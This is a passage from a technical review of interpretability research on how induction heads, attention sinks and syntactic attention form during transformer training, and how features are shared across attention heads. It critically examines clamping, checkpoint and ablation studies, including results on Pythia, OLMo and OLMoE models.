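| Copying | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
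| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Sudden changes disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the plateau: one attends and writes in the first layer, one matches in the second layer, and one copies. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Researchers often use the previous-token pattern to track how the circuit forms, but supplying a perfect version of that pattern made little difference to the curve.

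The more common method, measuring one part at each checkpoint of a normal run, would have missed this. Singh and colleagues tried it for copying by giving the induction head a perfect attention pattern at every checkpoint and recording the loss. The loss again changed abruptly, which would suggest that copying is difficult to learn by itself. But in the clamped run, where attention was perfect from the start, copying improved smoothly. Copying probably appeared late and suddenly in the normal run because it could not improve until attention became informative.

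Clamping is limited too, because it shows how one part learns when the others already work, which never happens in a normal run. The results can also depend on how the clamp is set up. To supply a perfect first layer, the researchers kept its output separate from the original token vectors, which made the remaining task somewhat easier. Forcing the previous-token pattern on all eight first-layer heads slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them normally help with copying.

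The decomposition explained how the data affect timing. Increasing the number of either image classes or labels delayed the sudden change. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in a language model for the same reason, but they did not test this.

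The full network formed several induction heads, and their effects added up. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98 per cent, and so did removing all the others. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make almost every head look unimportant. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and each was enough on its own for at least one of the strongest induction heads to work above chance. Because the connections were many-to-many, no single pair of heads made up the induction circuit.

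When Singh and colleagues disabled all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, the network still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but more slowly than the full network did. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network. The second to form was one of the slower heads when trained alone, which suggests that when a head forms depends partly on which others have already formed.

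### Which part forms first, and how long it takes

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order in which the three parts form. Their task gives the model N pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item and asks for its label. To make the analysis possible, they used two attention layers of one head each, merged the query and key matrices, and stored each layer's output beside its input instead of adding the two. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction.

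In experiments, only three of these 19 numbers grew large. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, matches the repeated item to what the first layer wrote, and the third, γ, turns the label that the second layer retrieves into the output. A model trained with only these three free to change learned in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

Muşat and colleagues counted each number as emerged when it passed 1/2. They proved that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. The time γ takes to emerge grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the induction head take about four times as long to form, at least when N is large.

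The reasons follow from what untrained attention does. The output stage, γ, can learn while attention is still uniform, as in Bietti and colleagues' experiment, because the correct label makes up about 1/N of the average. The untrained first layer also averages the tokens up to each position, so a label's position contains a faint trace of its own item, again of order 1/N, and no other label's position contains a stronger trace of that item. The signal for β is of order 1/N² because it combines this trace with the small share of attention that the correct label receives. Once β and γ are large, attending to the right item has an immediate benefit, and α rises quickly.

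The previous-token head therefore forms last in training, even though it acts first when the model reads a text. The proof of this order assumes that the input vectors are at right angles to each other, that the repeated item is always last in the list, and that only the three numbers can change. The reasoning about faint traces depends less on these details, and Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a different task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. In their simplified model, the first gradient step moves the second layer towards the solution, but the first layer gets a useful signal only at the second step. Their evidence for the same order in actual transformers was less clear.

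Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated the formation time for sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before. They described the plateau with two numbers, β for matching and δ for attending to the previous state. To a first approximation, the loss near the start depends only on the product βδ, so it is flat in every direction where both numbers are zero. The loss falls equally whether both become positive or both become negative, but the trained networks always reached the positive solution.

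This happens because each part is very slightly useful without the other. In a randomly drawn chain, the next state is a little more likely than usual to be the state before the current one, so attending one step back helps a little even without any matching. Matching also helps a little on its own because of the faint traces left by uniform attention, much as in Muşat and colleagues' account. Gibson and colleagues removed the first of these advantages by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence. As they had predicted, δ then grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, because its growth now depended on β.

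Gibson and colleagues' formula for the plateau's length is N / log N, where N is the length of the sequence. For a long context, this is far less than Muşat and colleagues' N². The difference probably comes from the data. Muşat and colleagues' sequences contain a single useful position, whose share of uniform attention shrinks as the context grows. In a chain with ten states, the current state recurs about once every ten positions, so a longer sequence also contains more useful positions. Ordinary text has both rare names and frequent words, and neither formula predicts how long the plateau lasts on it. Gibson and colleagues found that their formula no longer fits with more sophisticated optimizers or position codes.

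### Simpler strategies and rival circuits

So far, the plateau has been a time when the circuit's parts are too weak to help each other. A model can also spend it using a simpler strategy that works fairly well. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict Markov chains with two or three states, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. The models first predicted all states equally. Next they predicted each state by how often it had occurred in the sequence so far. After a long period of slow improvement, they switched abruptly to the best strategy, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state:

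P(next is j | current is i) = (c_ij + 1) / (n_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, n_i is the number of transitions out of i so far, and k is the number of states. With two states, if the current state has occurred eight times before and state 1 followed it six of those times, the prediction for state 1 is 7/10. The model computes such averages with what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head, which attends to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. One-layer models never made the switch.

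The frequency strategy seems to delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains in which overall frequencies carry no information, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Their simplified model suggests that the delay arises because the first gradient step favours attending to the current token, which the frequency strategy needs, and so draws the first layer away from the previous token, which induction requires.

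This analysis also unexpectedly predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would come to attend more to positions an odd number of steps back, although only the position one step back is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the sudden drop in loss. A half-formed attention pattern can thus include parts that have no purpose in the finished one.

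Gibson and colleagues studied a case where a different circuit can replace induction. They drew K Markov chains once and reused them throughout training, so a network could learn either to estimate the transition probabilities from the context or to memorise all K chains and identify which one had generated the sequence. Networks that estimated the probabilities from the context formed induction heads, although most of the information passed through the first MLP, which the textbook circuit doesn't need.

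The memorising networks developed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again attends to the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the sequence, rather than looking for a match, and averages these vectors. The second MLP combines the average with the current state to make the prediction. To check this account, the researchers took the average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

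Both circuits include a previous-token pattern in the first layer, so a researcher can't tell from its appearance in training which circuit is forming. Which one forms depends on K, the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, networks memorised without forming an induction head. Near that number, among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some memorised and others formed an induction head, with few cases in between. Gibson and colleagues attribute the outcome to a race between the circuits, since whichever predicts better early on receives more of the gradient.

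They tested this by changing how fast the two competing circuits formed during training. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for induction to prevail over memorisation. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, raised the number about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome therefore depends on which circuit forms sooner, which may not be the one that would eventually predict better.

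With somewhat more than 94 chains, networks formed an induction head first but later replaced it as they memorised the chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this replacement stops at around 7,000 chains, but they extrapolated that figure from how quickly the replacement slowed as K increased.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a similar loss in the character-labelling task. Each character class kept the same label throughout training, and the class to be labelled always appeared in the context, usually as a different drawing. A network could therefore copy the label from the context or memorize it. The researchers tested which it did by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, as an induction circuit would. Both strategies were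 present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the network gave the memorized label.

The final strategy still depended on the context, because the network found the remembered label among those shown and copied it. This requires almost the same second-layer heads as induction. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the overlap by exchanging weights between checkpoints. When they inserted the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network still showed the full rise and fall of in-context learning after the initial plateau. When they fixed the first layer at any one checkpoint, behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The change came from the first-layer heads, which had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

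The two strategies compete for control of the output, but they also help each other. In this setting, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slower strategy, which helped build the second-layer heads that both use. The researchers call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition". When they made the context example identical to the query example, the slower strategy lost its advantage and in-context learning persisted.

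In Singh and colleagues' networks, the second-layer heads' induction scores rose and then fell, though the heads' own weights contributed little to the change. A head's score can therefore change because of what happens in an earlier layer. Gibson and colleagues' networks lost induction in the opposite way, with the second layer changing while the first kept its previous-token pattern.

### What made induction heads traceable

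Researchers could follow the formation of induction heads closely because Elhage and colleagues had already worked out the finished circuit from the weights of a two-layer model. Later work could therefore examine when each part of the circuit formed. The behaviour is also simple to score, because the token an induction head should attend to in a repeated random sequence is known in advance.

The models were also small enough to train repeatedly. A standard run in Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiments took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so they could repeat it for each clamp. Retraining a large language model that often would be far too expensive. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found some induction heads that also matched on meaning, for example by attending to the corresponding word in another language. The random-token score identifies these as induction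 heads but doesn't measure that ability. Nobody can yet say in advance where most other heads in such a model should attend.

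## Following heads through the checkpoints of language models

For a handful of simple patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the first one, researchers do know in advance where a head should attend. They can look for these patterns in language models that others have trained, provided the developers published checkpoints. Each model in the Pythia family comes with 154. Eleven cover the first 512 training steps and the rest follow at every thousandth step up to 143,000, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. The usual procedure has four stages:

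1. Choose a series of checkpoints, closer together early in training, when models change fastest.
2. Run each checkpoint on the same test texts and measure how much attention every head gives to the position that the pattern calls for.
3. Count a head as showing the pattern if its score exceeds a threshold.
4. Ablate the heads found, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many other heads.

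*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applied this procedure to three models with about a billion active parameters each. The method comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, and *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* adds further ablations. All three papers are preprints by Xu alone.

### Scoring a head

Xu's test texts are 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contains a pair A B somewhere and ends in a second A, from which an induction head should attend to B. From the same final position, Xu also measures attention to the previous token, the earlier A, the first token, the final token itself and the tokens two to five places back. The score for each pattern is called selectivity:

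selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1 / (T − k))

Here T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. With one target among 256 tokens, uniform attention scores about 1, and a head that puts a fifth of its attention on the target scores 51. The highest possible score in this case is 255, yet Xu reports values in the thousands and even millions for some previous-token heads. A worked example in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* divides instead by the attention that the head actually gives to other positions, which would allow such values. Xu's threshold for an induction head is 50, so a head can qualify with only 16 to 20 per cent of its attention on the target, depending on the baseline.

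Many heads score highly on more than one pattern. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Classifying it by its highest score would make it a first-token head, but ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on induction. Xu therefore looks for induction heads among all heads, including those that score higher on another pattern.

The participation ratio doesn't require a target. Xu collects a head's output vectors at the final position of all 2,000 texts in a matrix, computes the singular values σ_i of that matrix, and sets

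p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

PR = exp(− Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

The result estimates how many directions the outputs span. Four equally strong directions give a ratio of 4, while two directions with shares of 90 and 10 per cent give about 1.4. A head that writes much the same thing whatever the text has a ratio near 1. (The name more often refers to a different formula; this one is also known as an effective rank.)

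In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training, when the head's induction selectivity was still 0.2. Selectivity passed 50 somewhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu examined ten induction heads across the three models and found that in all of them the ratio had risen by the time the head crossed the threshold.

The ratio is a weak early warning because it shows only that a head's output varies with the text. For first-layer heads in Pythia models, it starts at about 60, when the weights are still random, and then falls. The ratio can also miss heads that matter. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on the codeword task six times from different random weights, and the ratio picked out a different small group of heads each time. In one run, ablating the four heads it picked out lowered accuracy from 53 to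 27 per cent. Ablating four first-layer heads that it had not picked out, but that had mattered in another run, lowered accuracy to 25 per cent.

Ablation results are also hard to interpret at this scale. The fully trained billion-parameter models complete only 1 to 5 per cent of the random sequences correctly, so their accuracy has little room to fall. Removing Pythia 1B's three induction heads reduces it from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent. But when Xu removed nine different random groups of heads, matched by layer to a larger set of induction heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent, so a single control group can be very misleading.

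### Induction heads and attention sinks

Many heads in a fully trained language model put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Xu counts a head as a sink if the first token is its best-scoring target, with a selectivity of at least 30, and compares when sinks and induction heads appear.

Two of the three models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a token passes through only 8 of 64 alternative MLPs, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active for each token. The table gives the first checkpoint at which each condition held, in billions of training tokens.

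| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks in 10% of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks in 30% of heads | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| Sinks in 50% of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

Xu concludes that induction heads and attention sinks form in separate transitions. In OLMo and OLMoE, the later transition comes after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the earlier one.

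These dates are approximate because each change happened at some point between two checkpoints. OLMo acquired its third induction head between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sinks reached half of its heads between 117 and 264 billion, so the second event took roughly 5 to 26 times as many tokens as the first. OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so that figure is only an upper bound on when they formed.

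The two conditions also require very different numbers of heads. Of OLMo's 256 heads, one condition requires three, or about 1 per cent, and the other requires half, or 128. For OLMo, the order still holds under a fairer comparison, since Xu's table shows induction heads but no sinks at 23 billion tokens, although elsewhere in the paper Xu dates the first sink to 10 billion. We can't tell from these data which kind appeared first in the other two models. In OLMoE, nine heads (3.5 per cent) were already sinks at the first checkpoint, and in Pythia, both kinds were absent at 1.1 billion tokens and present at 6.3 billion. In all three models, sinks keep spreading long after the number of induction heads has settled.

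I would be more doubtful about Xu's distinction between sharp and gradual formation.

 

The share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring OLMo checkpoints, which Xu calls a phase transition, while it rose gradually in the other two models. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's whole training run, so the rise between them could also have been gradual. Using a threshold to count sinks hides gradual change too. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, the heads that end up as sinks in OLMoE have an average first-token selectivity of 4.6 at 20 billion tokens, 14 at 104 billion, 30 at 419 billion and 187 at 838 billion.

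Other work supports the induction dates for Pythia. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues studied different models, but their window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens also falls within Xu's interval.

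Xu had only one training run of each billion-parameter model, so the timing of each pattern's formation might depend on the random starting weights. However, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every run of Pythia-14M, a much smaller model. The timing of a pattern's formation may therefore be more repeatable than which heads produce it.

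### Where sinks form, and why

Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, and none in the first four layers of Pythia. Sinks appeared in the middle of the network and spread outwards. OLMo's first sink was in the fifth layer, and its third layer had none until the model had trained on 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, the third layer had none until about 2,500 billion tokens, halfway through training.

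Xu regards the absence of sinks from the first two layers as a property of the architecture, not something the models learned. Results from three trained models can't establish that, and they may depend on the test texts. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* reports that, on ordinary text, a group of ten heads in OLMo's first two layers mostly attends to the current token or the first token. Some early heads may therefore behave like sinks on real sentences but not on random tokens.

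The mechanism behind sinks may explain why they should favour later layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in the fully trained Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises at the same layer where that token's residual stream vector suddenly becomes much longer. If heads need this unusual vector to single out the first token, sinks can't form in layers before it appears. However, the fact that both changes occur at the same layer doesn't prove that the long vector causes the sink.

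*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed the process during training in models with the Pythia-410M architecture. Attention to the first token again rose sharply in the middle and later layers, and by the end of training the first token's vectors were unusually large in the same layers. Adding a gate that lets the model scale down attention's output greatly weakened both effects.

The softmax seems to be part of the cause of attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks emerge during pre-training once a model has trained effectively on enough data, even in small models. They did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation, where the weights need not sum to one. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first token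 can absorb that attention while contributing almost nothing to the output.

This agrees with the push on attention scores derived earlier. A position whose value vector is close to zero has a usefulness of about zero. If the average usefulness of the head's current mixture is negative, gradient descent raises that position's score.

### Heads that leave the circuit

In all three models, a head that became a sink stayed one. Induction heads were less stable. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction threshold when the circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In Pythia, five heads passed early and three at the end, with two in common, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. The similarity was also 0.33 in OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

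There are so few heads that adding or removing one changes the figure considerably, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the threshold from 30 to 100. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell far below this range, from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, unlike the other two models, the early heads stayed, and the overlap is low because others joined them.

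A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still contribute to induction, so Xu ablated the heads that had dropped out.

| Heads ablated | Change in accuracy when the circuit first appeared | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three drop-outs, all now sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: all drop-outs | −10.3 points | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one drop-out, now a sink | | −0.3 |
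| OLMoE: one drop-out, now attending to the earlier A | | −3.1 |

The heads that had become sinks no longer mattered for this task. The OLMoE head that had switched to attending to the earlier A still mattered, as did another OLMoE head that had attended to the earlier A throughout training and had never been an induction head. Removing the second of these heads lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

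The final-checkpoint figures are limited by the models' accuracy before ablation. An ablation can lower accuracy by 10 points only if accuracy starts at 10 per cent or more, but the finished models reached only 4 to 5 per cent. Both models had therefore become much worse at continuing random sequences. Ablating OLMoE's drop-outs still removed most of its remaining accuracy, so the change from −10.3 to −4.0 doesn't show that they had become less important.

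Heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token also fit the alternative induction circuit that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, in which one head finds the earlier copy and a later head shifts attention one position forward. The ablation shows that such heads matter in OLMoE and that searching only for the final attention step misses part of the circuit, but it doesn't show how later heads use them. Only OLMoE had drop-outs of this kind, so it is unclear how common they are.

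Tigges and colleagues had earlier found heads exchanging roles in tasks closer to ordinary language. In one, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it. In Pythia-160M, one head began doing this after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. In another task, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week stopped doing so late in training, just as a head in a later layer started.

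To see whether the method had also changed, the researchers worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on that information, and the name-mover heads use it to attend to the other name. For each step, the researchers measured the effect of ablating the heads in that role and divided it by the effect of ablating all heads that could have influenced the step. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training, choosing the heads again each time.

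The shares stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act last. The algorithm therefore persisted while the heads carrying it out changed. But the researchers derived the steps from the finished model, so the test measures the extent to which earlier checkpoints used the final method and could miss other methods they also used. The researchers studied the algorithm in detail on only this task, in one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

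Neither study establishes how one head takes over from another. One possibility is that several heads share a feature from the start, so the feature persists while their contributions to it change.

### When pattern and function come apart

Some induction heads in Pythia and OLMoE later became sinks, so the OLMo heads that later became sinks may also have been doing another job at step 1,000, when ablating them lowered accuracy. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu instead interprets this result as the function of a sink appearing before its pattern.

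The size of the effect is also uncertain. The effect appeared in accuracy but not in loss, where the result was 0.4 standard deviations from the average of five control groups. The paper doesn't state how many heads the group contained, and about 80 per cent of OLMo's heads eventually become sinks.

OLMoE gives a further reason to doubt that the damage comes from losing the sink. Ablating its future sinks lowered accuracy by 8.4 standard deviations relative to controls at 20 billion tokens and by 5.8 at 838 billion, although their average selectivity for the first token had risen from 4.6 to 187. If losing the sink were the cause, one would expect the damage to grow as that selectivity rose. A more direct test would block only each head's attention to the first token.

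At step 512, Pythia's previous-token heads had a clear pattern, but ablating them did no harm because the later heads that would use their output had hardly begun to form. The model's strongest induction head had a selectivity of only 3.9. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified model, by contrast, the previous-token head forms last. Attending to the previous token also helps a model process ordinary text in other ways, such as recognising common phrases, and this could lead the pattern to form before induction heads use it.

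Whether an ablation seems harmful also depends on the measure. When Xu removed a group of nine heads from the fully trained Pythia 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.05, but accuracy fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The average logit of the correct token, its raw score before conversion into a probability, dropped from 12.2 to 9.2. In the fully trained OLMo, removing any of five random groups of ten heads slightly lowered the loss. So a flat or lower loss after an ablation is poor evidence that the removed heads have no function.

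Xu found the nine-head group by looking for heads that focus their attention on the same texts. The same approach found a 22-head group in OLMoE, with a statistical signal well above chance, but removing that group improved the loss more than removing random heads did. So heads can behave alike without jointly helping the model's prediction.

Testing whether a pattern is needed for learning requires intervening during training, as Singh and colleagues did by clamping. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a transformer that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a noun to its adjective. The researchers measured this syntactic attention by how well they could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical links from the attention patterns alone.

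In three training runs that started from different random weights, syntactic attention rose abruptly at about the same point in training, during a steep drop in loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a test of whether a model can tell which of two similar sentences is grammatical. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so they were not an effect of thresholds.

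The researchers then added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} γ(i, j)

D(i) contains the words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between words i and j. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
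| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising the pattern throughout training prevented the abrupt improvement in grammar, from which Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for it. This is stronger evidence than the order of events alone, but "necessary" slightly overstates the result. The penalised models still scored above the 0.50 that guessing would give on BLiMP, so they learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also applied to all attention between grammatically linked words, which are often adjacent, so it may have disrupted more than the specialised heads. Rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar and made the loss much worse.

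When a penalty suppressed syntactic attention from the start of training, the loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training, which suggests that the model had found another strategy. Lifting the penalty before that point made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models, and when the penalty lasted longer, syntactic attention never rose abruptly. The advantage of the brief penalty was small and was no longer significant with longer training. Still, these runs show that whether a pattern forms can depend on what the model learned before it.

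## Features computed by several heads together

When one head loses a pattern and another gains it, a feature may have moved between them, or both heads may have computed part of the feature all along. Scoring heads one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

### How heads and features can fail to match

Because the outputs of a layer's heads add together, one can measure how much each head contributes to a feature. Let d be the direction that represents the feature in the residual stream, and o_h the output of head h at one position. The layer's total contribution to the feature is

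c = Σ_h c_h, with c_h = o_h · d

and c_h / c is head h's share. When no single head has the whole share, there are two quite different explanations.

Several heads may do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' small networks, each of the stronger induction heads favours the right answer by itself, and the others only add to that effect.

In attention superposition, a feature is spread across several heads, so that no head carries it alone. Each head's output may then favour a wrong answer even though their sum favours the right one. Two heads that contribute equally could be duplicates, or each could compute only part of the feature. Removing one duplicate weakens the correct answer, while removing a head that computes part of the feature can change the answer.

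A third mismatch is that a single head can do several unrelated jobs. Researchers call such a head polysemantic. All three mismatches can occur in the same layer. A head might do one job alone, duplicate another head's work on a second, and do part of a third.

### Two heads, three rules

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea of attention superposition using one-layer transformers trained on random tokens, in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C". The researchers chose skip-trigrams that share the same A but predict a different C, and called them OV-incoherent.

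"Keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay" are two such rules. As the first section explained, a single head that handles both also raises the probability of "keep in bay", because its OV circuit receives only the vector at "keep". When the training data contained more such rules than the models had heads, the models encoded rules across several heads. In Anthropic's example, every rule involves at least two heads.

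In a constructed example, two heads store three rules, with "keep … to → yourself" added to the other two. When head 1 attends to "keep", it adds +2 to the logit of "mind", −2 to that of "bay" and +1 to that of "yourself". When head 2 attends to "keep", it adds −2, +2 and +1 to the same logits. A head that doesn't attend to "keep" attends to a position from which it copies nothing.

| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | mind | bay | yourself |
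|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | Head 1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| at | Head 2 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| to | Both | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The correct word always has the highest logit. For the third rule, the two heads' contributions cancel for "mind" and "bay" and add up for "yourself". Someone who studied head 1 alone would see it attend from "to" to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", and conclude that the model had learned "keep to mind".

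Counting rules against heads turned out to be misleading, however. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), the researchers worked out what a two-head model does and found that two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent rules with zero loss. In terms of the same example, the method works like this:

1. Head 1 always attends to the current word and raises its completion as if "keep" had occurred. At "in" it raises "mind", at "at" it raises "bay".
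2. Head 2 attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and copies nothing from there. If the text doesn't contain "keep", head 2 attends to the current word and adds the exact negative of head 1's output.

With "keep" in the text, head 1's prediction stands. Without it, the two outputs cancel and the model predicts all words equally. Each head has a describable role, but neither role is a skip-trigram, so Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. In trained models, each head implements a subset of the rules instead of one of the two roles.

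I think this correction matters more than the original result, because it shows that a feature can look spread across heads when a researcher has split the computation into the wrong pieces. The conditional would also make an ablation test misleading. Removing head 2 does harm only on texts without "keep", since head 1 already gives the right answer on the rest, and a test of these rules would probably leave out texts without "keep".

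### When each head sees half of the answer

In a second toy model, heads work together for a different reason. The token at the reading position is always the same, but the correct prediction depends on two earlier tokens, each a number from 1 to 4. Researchers call this the OV-coherent case. Each pair of numbers has its own completion, regardless of order. A one-layer model with two heads learned the task perfectly.

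Each head learned a strict order of priority. In one trained model, head 1 attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head 2 has the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains only a 3 and a 4, head 1 attends to the 3 and head 2 attends to the 4.

- Head 1 attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 had there been one, so the other number must be 1, 3 or 4. It raises the completions of the pairs (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4).
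- Head 2 attends to the 4. The other number can't be 1, so the head raises the completions of (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4).

Only the completion of (3, 4) gets support from both heads, and neither head's output identifies the pair on its own. Because the softmax makes positions compete, a head's attention to one token also carries information about which other tokens are absent, and the OV circuit can use that information.

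Here too, a single head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, so the two-head solution doesn't show that the model lacked capacity. Nobody knows how common such preference orders are in language models. Luger and colleagues call this an open question in their work on HeadVis, because they examined one pair of positions at a time and could not see logic that depends on competition between positions.

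### Mixing five features into two heads

Anthropic's later toy model comes closer to superposition as researchers know it from neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers began with five "true" attentional features, each with its own attention pattern A_f and OV matrix W_f. They then trained a matrix M to mix the five into two heads, using the same mixing weights for the patterns and the OV matrices. If X holds the residual stream vectors, the two heads together produce

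Σ_f Σ_g (MᵀM)_fg A_f X W_g

The terms with f = g are the features themselves. The others are errors, in which one feature's content is moved by another's attention pattern. Removing all the errors would require the five columns of M to be at right angles to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions. If the columns were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs −0.81.

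An error has no effect if the pattern A_f is zero between the two positions, or if there is nothing for W_g to copy. The ReLU after the heads replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the remaining errors. Sharing therefore does little harm when features are rarely active. The trained columns formed a regular geometric shape, much like features in toy models of neurons. Anthropic saw this when the OV matrices were sparse, but generally not when they were dense.

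The toy model is given its five attention patterns and mixes them linearly. A real head has to produce its pattern with one softmax over query-key scores, and the result may be nothing like a weighted sum of several patterns. The toy model therefore shows that two heads could hold five features if the patterns were available, but not whether gradient descent would learn QK circuits that produce them.

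### Gated attention blocks

If a layer stores rules by reinforcement and cancellation, one can try to train a layer with more heads, in which each rule has its own head. A gated attention block is such a layer. Each of its heads learns an additional query vector and key vector for every position. The dot product of the additional query at one position and the additional key at another, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is a gate that multiplies the attention weight between the two positions.

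Training rewards the block for reproducing the original layer's output and penalises opening the gates of several heads for the same pair of positions. The penalty is

(Σ_h g_h^0.6)^(1/0.6)

where g_h is the gate of head h. One fully open gate costs 1, while four gates that are each a quarter open cost about 2.5, so concentrating a rule in one head is cheaper.

In one test, a model with four heads had learned five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Four of them each depended on one head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. After training, an eight-head gated block stored each skip-trigram in a single head. When the researchers set the outputs of any combination of the other heads to zero, the model still ranked the correct token first.

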